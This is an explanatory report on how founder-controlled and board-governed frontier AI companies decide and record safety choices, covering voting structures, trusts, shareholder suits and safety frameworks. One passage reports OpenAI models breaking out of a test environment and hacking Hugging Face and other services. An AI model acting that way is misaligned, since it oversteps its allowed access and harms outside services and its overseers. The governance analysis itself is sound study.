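# How founder-controlled AI companies make and record safety decisions

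## What a safety decision is and what founder control means

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Many times a year, each has to decide whether a system is safe enough to train further, use or sell. At some of these companies, a founder has enough votes to outvote all the other shareholders combined. At others, a board, a trust or a foundation can dismiss the chief executive. Regulators, investors and employees who have to judge how such a company handles danger will suspect that this difference matters, but it is much less obvious whether founder control makes safety decisions better or worse.

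The safety decisions in this report concern frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Lawmakers need a more precise definition of "frontier", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies the term to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. The law's text appears in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

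A safety decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw an AI system, or to change its safeguards, where serious harm is a possible result. What counts as serious is a matter of judgement. The Californian law limits the term "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars of property. Many decisions below this high threshold still deserve scrutiny.

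### The kinds of safety decision

Safety decisions arise roughly in order during training, internal use and release, and then when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows much the same order.

The earliest safety decision is whether to start a training run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning that August. Meanwhile, it ran smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Companies also decide whether to continue a run that is under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

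The next stage is use inside the company, which can begin well before any customer sees the model. Staff may let a new model write code and work on the company's own servers, so it can do damage even without being released. Anthropic reported a new precaution in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model). Before opening an early version to widespread internal use on February 24, the company set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might harm its internal infrastructure.

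Release is the safety decision that outsiders notice, and it can be partial. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. According to the system card, this restriction was not required by the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what results trigger action. The company's leaders used their discretion, and who holds power matters most in discretionary decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had started releasing models to selected partners first, or slowing some releases.

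A company can also tighten or loosen a safeguard on a model it already has. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended its automated monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Loosening a safeguard is also a safety decision, though it tends to attract less attention. For example, after a security incident that summer, OpenAI stopped many research tasks and then let them resume one by one under new controls.

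That incident is also the clearest example of the last kind of safety decision, how to respond when something has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then stopped using its frontier models for research work in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused some training for two weeks.

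Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the OpenAI case, they note, engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The chief executive and directors may not have heard about the traffic before the audit.

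### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own an ordinary company but decide very little of what it does. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. The directors, acting as a board, hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and give guidance on strategy. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes this role for venture-backed start-ups. Some directors are independent, meaning they do not work for the company or have significant business ties to it, so they can judge its managers without fearing for their own income. The chief executive runs the company day to day.

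The chief executive or someone more junior makes safety decisions, unless the board has reserved them for itself. Shareholders can influence these decisions only indirectly, by replacing directors, who can then replace the chief executive. In the typical start-up Fan and Nguyen describe, a group of investors holds most of the votes and can therefore replace the directors.

Founder control means that one or more founders hold enough votes to decide shareholder matters and, usually, who sits on the board. Founders usually get this control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than the shares sold to the public, often ten to one. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everybody else's carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%.

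A controlled company is one that claims a stock-exchange status available when one holder or group has most of the votes. The status exempts the company from some rules on independent directors. Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing an investors' letter about SpaceX, that such a company need not have a board with an independent majority or committees for nominations and pay.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the shareholders' financial interests. This legal form does not determine who holds the votes, so a founder could control a public benefit corporation as firmly as any other company. A company is board-governed if its directors can remove the chief executive without a controlling founder's consent.

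Five companies make up the comparison:

- SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI, the maker of the Grok models, since February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its own AI models under the control of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.
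- Alphabet owns Google and Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold supervoting shares, but a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs it.
- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects most of its directors.
- OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation.

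Co-founders also lead Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and OpenAI (Sam Altman). Neither has enough votes to keep his job if the board wants to remove him, so neither company is founder-controlled in the sense used here.

### Five questions to ask of any safety decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Ownership mainly affects institutional control, which an assessor can examine with five questions, most of them adapted from the record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to keep.

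1. Who decided? The answer should be a decision owner, an identifiable person who has authority over the decision and answers for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues will not accept a committee or a job title, because responsibility tends to dissolve in them. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic assigns the final judgement on the model's risk assessment to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Of the limited release it writes "we decided", and an assessor would want to ask who that was.

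2. On what evidence? Test results may settle less than they seem to. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had outgrown many of its most objective tests, which left the company leaning on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff. With evidence like that, it matters whether the decision owner understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains exercises for finding out. One asks the decision-maker to imagine that the choice has proved unsafe six months later and to explain what he or she misjudged. Another introduces new evidence and asks how the decision would change.

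3. Who could object? An objection counts for most when it comes before the decision, from somebody whose pay and promotion do not depend on going ahead. It also matters whether that person has stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, or can only advise. OpenAI gives a limited form of it to its safety, security and research teams. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. Pausing one task is a long way from blocking a product launch.

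4. What did anyone write down? A decision record is a document made before a decision takes effect, stating the evidence, the objections, the decision owner and the reasons. The timing is essential. If a company logs an objection only afterwards, Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, the record shows that somebody heard the dissent and leaves open whether it could have changed anything.

5. Who outside could check? The assessor needs to know what outsiders see, who pays them and what they can do if they disagree. At most laboratories, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

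Rosenbacke and colleagues argue largely by analogy. They draw on fifty older mechanisms, including the rocket launch that a single "no-go" can hold and the Toyota assembly line that any worker can stop. These analogies are a good reason to ask the questions, but they are weaker support for the idea that AI companies with good answers make safer choices, which the history of car factories cannot show. A company may also have a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. When a founder has full control, it may be very easy to say who made a decision but very hard to name anyone who could have stopped it.

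### Two starting intuitions about founder control

A 2018 interview covers most of the disagreement about founder control. Klein, then a journalist at Vox, was asking Zuckerberg about Facebook's troubles with false news and election interference. Zuckerberg said he felt lucky that Facebook was a controlled company: "We are not at the whims of short-term shareholders." Klein replied that Zuckerberg's voting control protected him from the market but also gave him a great deal of personal power, and that nobody elects Facebook's chief executive. Zuckerberg called that a fair question.

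On the hopeful reading, founder control helps safety because a founder whom investors cannot dismiss is free to accept the cost of caution. OpenAI says that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and investors who have paid for growth have reason to resent both. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that capital mostly rewards speed. Zuckerberg gave Klein a small example from outside AI. Facebook had changed its News Feed to favour posts from friends and family, people spent slightly less time on the site, and he defended the change whatever Wall Street thought of it in the near term. Klein had already relayed a retort from Tristan Harris, a critic of the company, that Zuckerberg could never cut that time by half because Wall Street and his own board would "freak out". Even a founder whose votes protect his job can see the share price fall or the company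 struggle to raise money.

Founder control also doesn't determine how a founder will use it. The same freedom that lets him slow down lets him speed up, and then the worry is that nobody can stop him. *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-state, and He's the King* (Farrell, Levi and O'Reilly, 2018) draws on decades of research in political economy on how hard it is to check a king's powers. Fortune (2021) made a similar complaint about Facebook, whose board had that year rejected proposals that might have weakened Zuckerberg's control by installing an independent chair. The investors who wrote about SpaceX said that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his post only if he votes against himself. A founder in that position may also hear less bad news, because directors who owe him their seats have little to gain by bringing it. The Council of Institutional Investors, quoted in Reuters' *From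 Meta to SpaceX* (2026), warns that a "founder-knows-best approach" can leave executives blind to the need for a change of strategy.

Financial research does not settle the matter. Reuters cites one study that found that American companies with more than one class of shares outperformed others over five and ten years. Another found that investors initially pay a premium for such companies, but that it fades and becomes a discount about seven to nine years after they go public. The second finding fits the idea that a founder's judgement is most valuable early on. But both studies are about shareholders' money, and a company can earn high returns for its shareholders while putting other people at risk.

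The worry also rests on the assumption that the people who lose power under founder control would otherwise have used it for safety. Shareholders might well have used it to demand a faster release. Directors who have the power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had threatened to leave, and by November 22 he was chief executive again.

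## Establish who can overrule the founder

Despite Altman's quick return, legal power is the place to start because outsiders can look it up. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its sections on management and capital stock explain who elects the directors, who can remove the chief executive and who can change these rules. Once the company is listed, its annual proxy statement updates the voting figures.

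### Counting the votes

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, he has a majority of the votes when he owns more than one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. With a fraction *f* of the shares, he casts 10*f* votes and the others cast 1 − *f*, and 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f* when *f* is greater than 1/11. Shares without votes lower the threshold further, to about 4.5% of the total if they make up half of the company's shares.

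Real companies are messier, because founders also own ordinary shares and other people own some of the supervoting ones. The general formula is:

Founder's share of the votes = (10 × founder's supervoting shares + founder's ordinary shares) ÷ (10 × all supervoting shares + all ordinary shares)

SpaceX filed several figures for Musk's share of the voting power. The 85.1% that the press quoted dates from before the company's flotation in June 2026. A footnote in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this figure includes 350 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, that Musk had an option to buy but did not yet own. On the same basis, he would have 84.4% after the flotation. The filing's cover gives a post-flotation figure of 82.4%, which excludes the options.

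The formula gives the same figure as the cover. After the sale, Musk would own 5.219 billion of the 5.696 billion Class B shares and 0.849 billion of the 7.380 billion Class A shares, which would give him 53.0 billion of 64.3 billion votes, or 82.4%. The banks that sold the shares could also buy extra ones, and the filing puts his share of the vote at 82.3% if they bought them all. SpaceX later announced that they had, so an assessor should use 82.3% for the company as it stood just after the flotation.

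About a fifth of the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. The board granted him 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares in early 2026. He earns a billion of them only if the company reaches a series of market values and sets up a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend partly on data centres in space. He can vote all of them in the meantime. The grant shows how far voting power can exceed ownership, though Musk would still control SpaceX without it, with about 78% of the votes.

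### Where founders hold the votes

At many companies with supervoting shares, control depends on the total vote. SpaceX's charter also gives Class B shareholders a separate vote to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight. All shareholders together elect the other three. Musk has a majority in both votes. He can remove any other director, with or without a reason, and he doesn't need to call a meeting because the charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by written consent.

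The directors cannot remove Musk on their own. He can lose his position as chief executive, chairman or board member only if the holders of most Class B shares approve, and he holds 91.6% of them.

This separate vote makes his control more durable than it looks from the 82.3% figure. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk could sell nine-tenths of his and still outvote the other Class B holders. If he also sold his Class A shares, he would own less than 4% of the company and no longer control the general vote, but he could still choose most of the board and veto his own dismissal. Class B holders can elect most directors for as long as any Class B share exists, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits.

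Shareholders must meet two conditions just to put a proposal to a vote. They must have owned at least $1 million worth of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, and they must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without soliciting Musk.

SpaceX plans to use some of the exemptions available to controlled companies. Antonio Gracias, whom the board did not count as independent, was due to join the committee that handles both pay and nominations. The board still classed five of its eight directors as independent, which is the majority that other listed companies must have. Ira Ehrenpreis passed the stock exchange's independence test while also sitting on the board of Tesla, where Musk is chief executive. The test does not cover who can remove a director, and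 Musk can remove any director at SpaceX.

SpaceX planned only two standing committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The filing does not list AI safety among the main duties of either, although the audit committee helps oversee legal compliance. The company leaves risk assessment mainly to its managers, whom the board oversees.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is a little weaker. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares, because Class B shares carry ten votes each. He has no separate right to appoint most directors, and his votes do not formally stop the board from dismissing him as chief executive, though he could replace the directors who tried. The difference still matters to an assessor, because a Meta board that wanted him gone could dismiss him first and force him to overrule it in public.

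Zuckerberg's control also depends on keeping enough shares. In 2016, Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting stock so that he could give away most of his wealth and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan the following year.

Alphabet has gone further by issuing non-voting stock. Its Class A shares carry one vote, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. In 2025 its founders, Page and Brin, together held just over half the votes with only about 6% of the shares, well below the one-eleventh they would have needed without non-voting stock. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a director, the outside shareholders would decide. Pichai, the hired chief executive, has no controlling stake, so the board can dismiss him. The two founders can replace the board if they act together.

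### Where a trust or foundation chooses the board

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares, and three of them exist only to distribute power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them:

- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.
- **Class T** is a single share with which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.
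- **Class E** shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes on a few specified matters.

None of these has any claim on profits. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights but no general vote.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. The co-founders can therefore choose three directors by themselves but not the fourth they would need for a majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers as if they were percentages of the same vote.

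If the trust's four directors agree, they can dismiss Amodei against the wishes of every co-founder. That makes Anthropic board-governed, even though it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. But they need all four votes if the other three directors all oppose them. In October, before the flotation, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one vacant trust seat. The chief executive had the right to break ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted management without another director's support.

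The Class F share differs from ordinary supervoting stock because its power does not depend on how much of the company the founders own. Lichtenberg reported that each co-founder had about 240 million Class A shares (*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Together, the seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2%. Ten-vote shares would not give them a majority at that level, but the Class F share still would. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%, have no say in the general vote.

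Two rules limit the Class F share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide and no minority of the founders can control the 50.1%. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. No comparable rule ends Musk's Class B rights if he stops working at SpaceX. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date either, so the trust could gain influence as founders leave.

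It is less certain whether the trust can resist the founders in the meantime. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from the Class E shares. In September, the company planned to use these shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The charter sets the required majority and the matters on which employees vote, and an assessor should read those clauses before relying on the trust as a check on the founders.

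When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it already allowed large enough supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The certificate of incorporation in force just before the flotation contained no such provision, as loops noted, and the trust agreement itself was not public.

The founders need the employees' agreement, which is a real obstacle, but employees are not independent of the people who manage them and set their pay. They also own stock, so a cautious decision by the trust's directors could cost them money. But many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern with safety, and they might refuse to help remove a trust that was defending it. No public test of the override has shown which consideration would matter more.

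Anthropic says it created its trust because public-benefit status alone does not make directors answerable to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are independent of shareholders, who do not elect them. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote, so they answer only to themselves.

The trustees also have a narrow job, which is to choose directors and give advice. They have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government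 on security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description, although a trust that only picks directors may need judgement about people more than knowledge of models.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI's business. Its financial stake was about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's. But the foundation is a weaker second check on Altman than it appears. After the restructuring, most of the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so someone who lost an argument on the company's board might have to appeal to much the same people at the foundation.

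There is little evidence of how such arrangements fare under pressure. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, is about bodies that can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever installed one. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are a reason to ask who controls the money, the staff and the chief executive's job, as well as who can appoint directors.

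### A scale of founder power

The five companies form a scale, with the founder's power at its greatest in the top row.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Class B holders elect five of eight and all shareholders elect three. Musk has a majority in both votes. | Only the Class B holders, which in practice means Musk | The Class B holders must approve any change to their rights, so Musk has a veto. |
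| Meta | All voting shareholders. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it | The board and shareholders. Zuckerberg's votes decide the shareholders' part. |
| Alphabet | All voting shareholders. Page and Brin together have just over half the votes. | The board, but the two founders can replace it if they agree | The board and shareholders. The two founders decide the shareholders' part if they agree. |
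| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven. The general vote, in which the co-founders have 50.1%, elects three. | A majority of the board. The trust can replace its four directors. | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading. |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | The foundation, within commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California |

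A company's position on the scale can change. Anthropic's flotation moved it some way towards founder control, because the co-founders gained a guaranteed majority of the general vote, though the trust kept its four seats. An assessor should therefore date every voting figure and check the charter again after a flotation, merger or restructuring.

### What directors and shareholders can enforce in court

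People without enough votes to overrule the founder may still be able to sue. The usual route is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Members of the public harmed by an AI system cannot bring one unless they also own shares.

Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the risks that are central to the business. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 court ruling involving a health-care company of that name. Directors can breach it by making no good-faith attempt to set up a system that would bring such risks to their attention, or by knowingly ignoring the warnings it produces. Courts treat both as bad faith, so directors cannot rely on the usual charter clause that protects them from paying damages for carelessness.

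For decades almost every such claim failed at an early stage. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court gave the duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the government's food-safety regulations, but the court let the case go ahead because following them did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

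Two years later, a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and heard about it mostly when managers chose to raise it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

The reasoning could also apply to a company whose main product is a frontier model. An assessor could ask which committee is responsible for model safety, how often it meets, and which test results managers must report. A board that couldn't answer would resemble Blue Bell's. A 2023 Delaware ruling about McDonald's held that officers also have a duty of oversight, so managers who hid a danger from the board can be sued too.

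However, the duty requires directors only to pay attention, not to be cautious. A board that receives a frank report, discusses it and approves a risky release has probably met its obligation. The strongest claims usually also involve a broken law, so new statutory duties on AI developers could give shareholders stronger grounds to sue. Shareholders normally sue after the harm has happened, so a suit may make the next board more careful but is a poor way to stop a release planned for next week.

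Founder control does not block these suits altogether. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former directors of Meta went on trial in Delaware over claims that they had failed to protect users' privacy. They settled on the second day, before most of the expected witnesses testified. But shareholders must generally ask the board to sue first, or show that the directors could not judge such a request fairly. Delaware's courts do not assume that directors lack independence merely because a controlling founder put them on the board.

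#### Access to records

Whether a shareholder's suit can proceed often depends on documents. A Delaware shareholder can inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing if there is some credible basis for suspicion. The shareholders in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases used board papers obtained in this way. Omissions from the minutes helped them most, because the courts could infer that the directors had never discussed the missing subject.

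In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now generally obtain formal records, such as minutes and the materials that directors received, but usually not emails. Shareholders may therefore be unable to obtain a warning that staff discussed only in internal messages, which makes it more important for a company to keep a proper decision record and put it before the board. Directors have much wider access and can inspect any records reasonably related to their job. A director worried about a model can use that right long before anyone sues.

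#### How Texas law and SpaceX's bylaws narrow these routes

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its shareholders have far less power to sue. Its bylaws allow a derivative suit only by shareholders who together own at least 3% of the company, which was about $53 billion of stock at the expected offering price of $135 a share. Among the holders whose stakes appear in the filing's ownership table, only Musk and the funds Gracias manages had that much.

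Even if a suit meets this requirement, Texas law presumes that the directors of a listed company acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. The shareholder must overcome one of those presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Under this test, shareholders would find it much harder than under Delaware's to hold a board liable for never setting up a safety committee, unless they could prove that the omission was intentional misconduct.

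Texas also gives shareholders less access to company records. A shareholder must have held shares for six months or own at least 5% of the company's shares before asking to inspect records. Emails and text messages generally do not count as company records unless they put a corporate decision into effect.

SpaceX's bylaws require disputes between shareholders and the company or its leaders, including claims under federal securities law, to go to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court. If another court makes a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up trial by jury and cannot join together in a class action unless the company agrees, which makes a small claim hardly worth bringing. Anyone who later asks a court to confirm or overturn an arbitration award must file the papers under seal as far as the law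 allows. Journalists and regulators often use lawsuit documents to learn how a company made a decision, and sealed arbitration would remove that source too.

Delaware does not allow a company to stop shareholders from suing in Delaware courts over breaches of directors' duties. It also gives shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation a separate right to sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. To use it, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An Anthropic shareholder could therefore bring such a claim with a tiny fraction of the stake that a SpaceX shareholder would need for a derivative suit. Winning would be harder, because a court will normally accept any balance chosen by directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, provided that a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

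SpaceX concedes in its filing that a court could refuse to enforce its clauses on arbitration, jury trials and the choice of court. If the arbitration clause fails, those cases would go to a federal court in Houston under the bylaws. The 3% threshold and the presumption in the directors' favour would remain, because both are based on Texas statutes.

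## Check which decisions are fixed in advance and who makes them

Voting power determines who could overturn a company's decision about a dangerous model. A company uses a safety framework to try to make some of these decisions in advance. Where nobody can outvote the founder, the framework may be the only stated limit on what he does with such a model. He can usually have it rewritten, so the rules for amending it deserve as much attention as the rules for testing.

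METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies. California now requires large developers to have such a policy.

Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have a certain safeguard working before it goes further. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, called for stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a rule fixes a decision in advance only if, before the test results come in, the company names the ability, the safeguard and the person who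 will judge the results.

### The five frameworks side by side

Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should note the date of each version. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document on May 28, it said the first remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and, since December 2025, a separate compliance framework.

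The table covers the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the decision-makers in the last column, except for xAI's.

| Company and version | What sets the limit | What happens at the limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 30, 2026 | Whether xAI finds the risk "acceptable" | No public release until it does | "xAI" |
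| Meta, as of December 2025 | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development if the risk is critical and it cannot reduce it | A leadership team |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Safeguards, some of them only possibilities | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |
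| OpenAI, version 2, April 15, 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | "OpenAI Leadership" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | Capability thresholds | Stronger security and release safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

Some limits are much more precise than others. Under its 2026 document, OpenAI puts a model in the top tier for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, which outside experts could test. Meta's limit seems to depend partly on its rivals, because a model that only matches what another company has already released may not "uniquely" enable anything. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards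 slip across the industry.

A company can also leave out a danger. Meta's thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the other four companies also covered some form of loss of control over AI. In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI included manipulation again in the 2026 document it wrote to satisfy regulators, but it set no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory.

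#### When the companies test and what they count as evidence

Stelling and colleagues gave full marks for the timing of tests only to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, because it set intervals in both time and computing power. OpenAI tests models before deployment and decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. xAI must carry out a full assessment at least once a year and "may" also run smaller evaluations when it updates a model or after a serious incident.

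xAI's rule leaves an important case unclear. It must find the risk acceptable before it releases a model to the public, but a fresh evaluation of an updated model is optional. An assessor would need to know whether xAI treats a new version of Grok as a release or as an update.

All five companies look at more than test scores. xAI lists expert interviews, incident data, attempts by specialists to break the safeguards, and monitoring after release. xAI and OpenAI base their final finding on an overall judgement of the evidence, which is reasonable when tests are unreliable but makes the result hard to predict.

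OpenAI at least describes how it has handled doubt. It treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did this with Astra in August 2026. By September 1 it had enough evidence to decide, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model did meet the Critical threshold for hacking, the first to do so.

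### Who gives the final answer

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the planned protections. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

The group has no stop authority. OpenAI's leaders make the decisions and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse decisions. OpenAI has therefore said who advises and who can overrule, but "OpenAI Leadership" is not a decision owner in the sense used here because it does not identify a person.

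An advisory group also depends on the staff who supply its evidence. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Head of Preparedness is one of the officers who may propose changes to the 2026 document, so an assessor could ask who holds that post and how many people work for them.

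Anthropic gives more authority to a single office. Under version 2.2, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and release decisions. The Mythos Preview system card still relied on the office in April 2026, after the February revision.

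Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or mainly advises and challenges the people who do. This matters most when the officer and the chief executive disagree. If a release needs the officer's approval, the officer can block it, but if the officer only advises, the chief executive can go ahead anyway.

#### Whether the board hears about it

Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10% or less for oversight by a board-level risk committee. A controlling founder could replace the members of such a committee, but if the board had to be informed, the evidence would still be in papers that shareholders may later be able to inspect.

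#### Who can change the rules

Seven officers or groups at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel, may propose changes to its 2026 document. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval. OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

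Anthropic's version 2.2 required board approval and consultation with the trust for changes. Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". xAI writes that it will review its framework periodically and may change its approach as it learns more.

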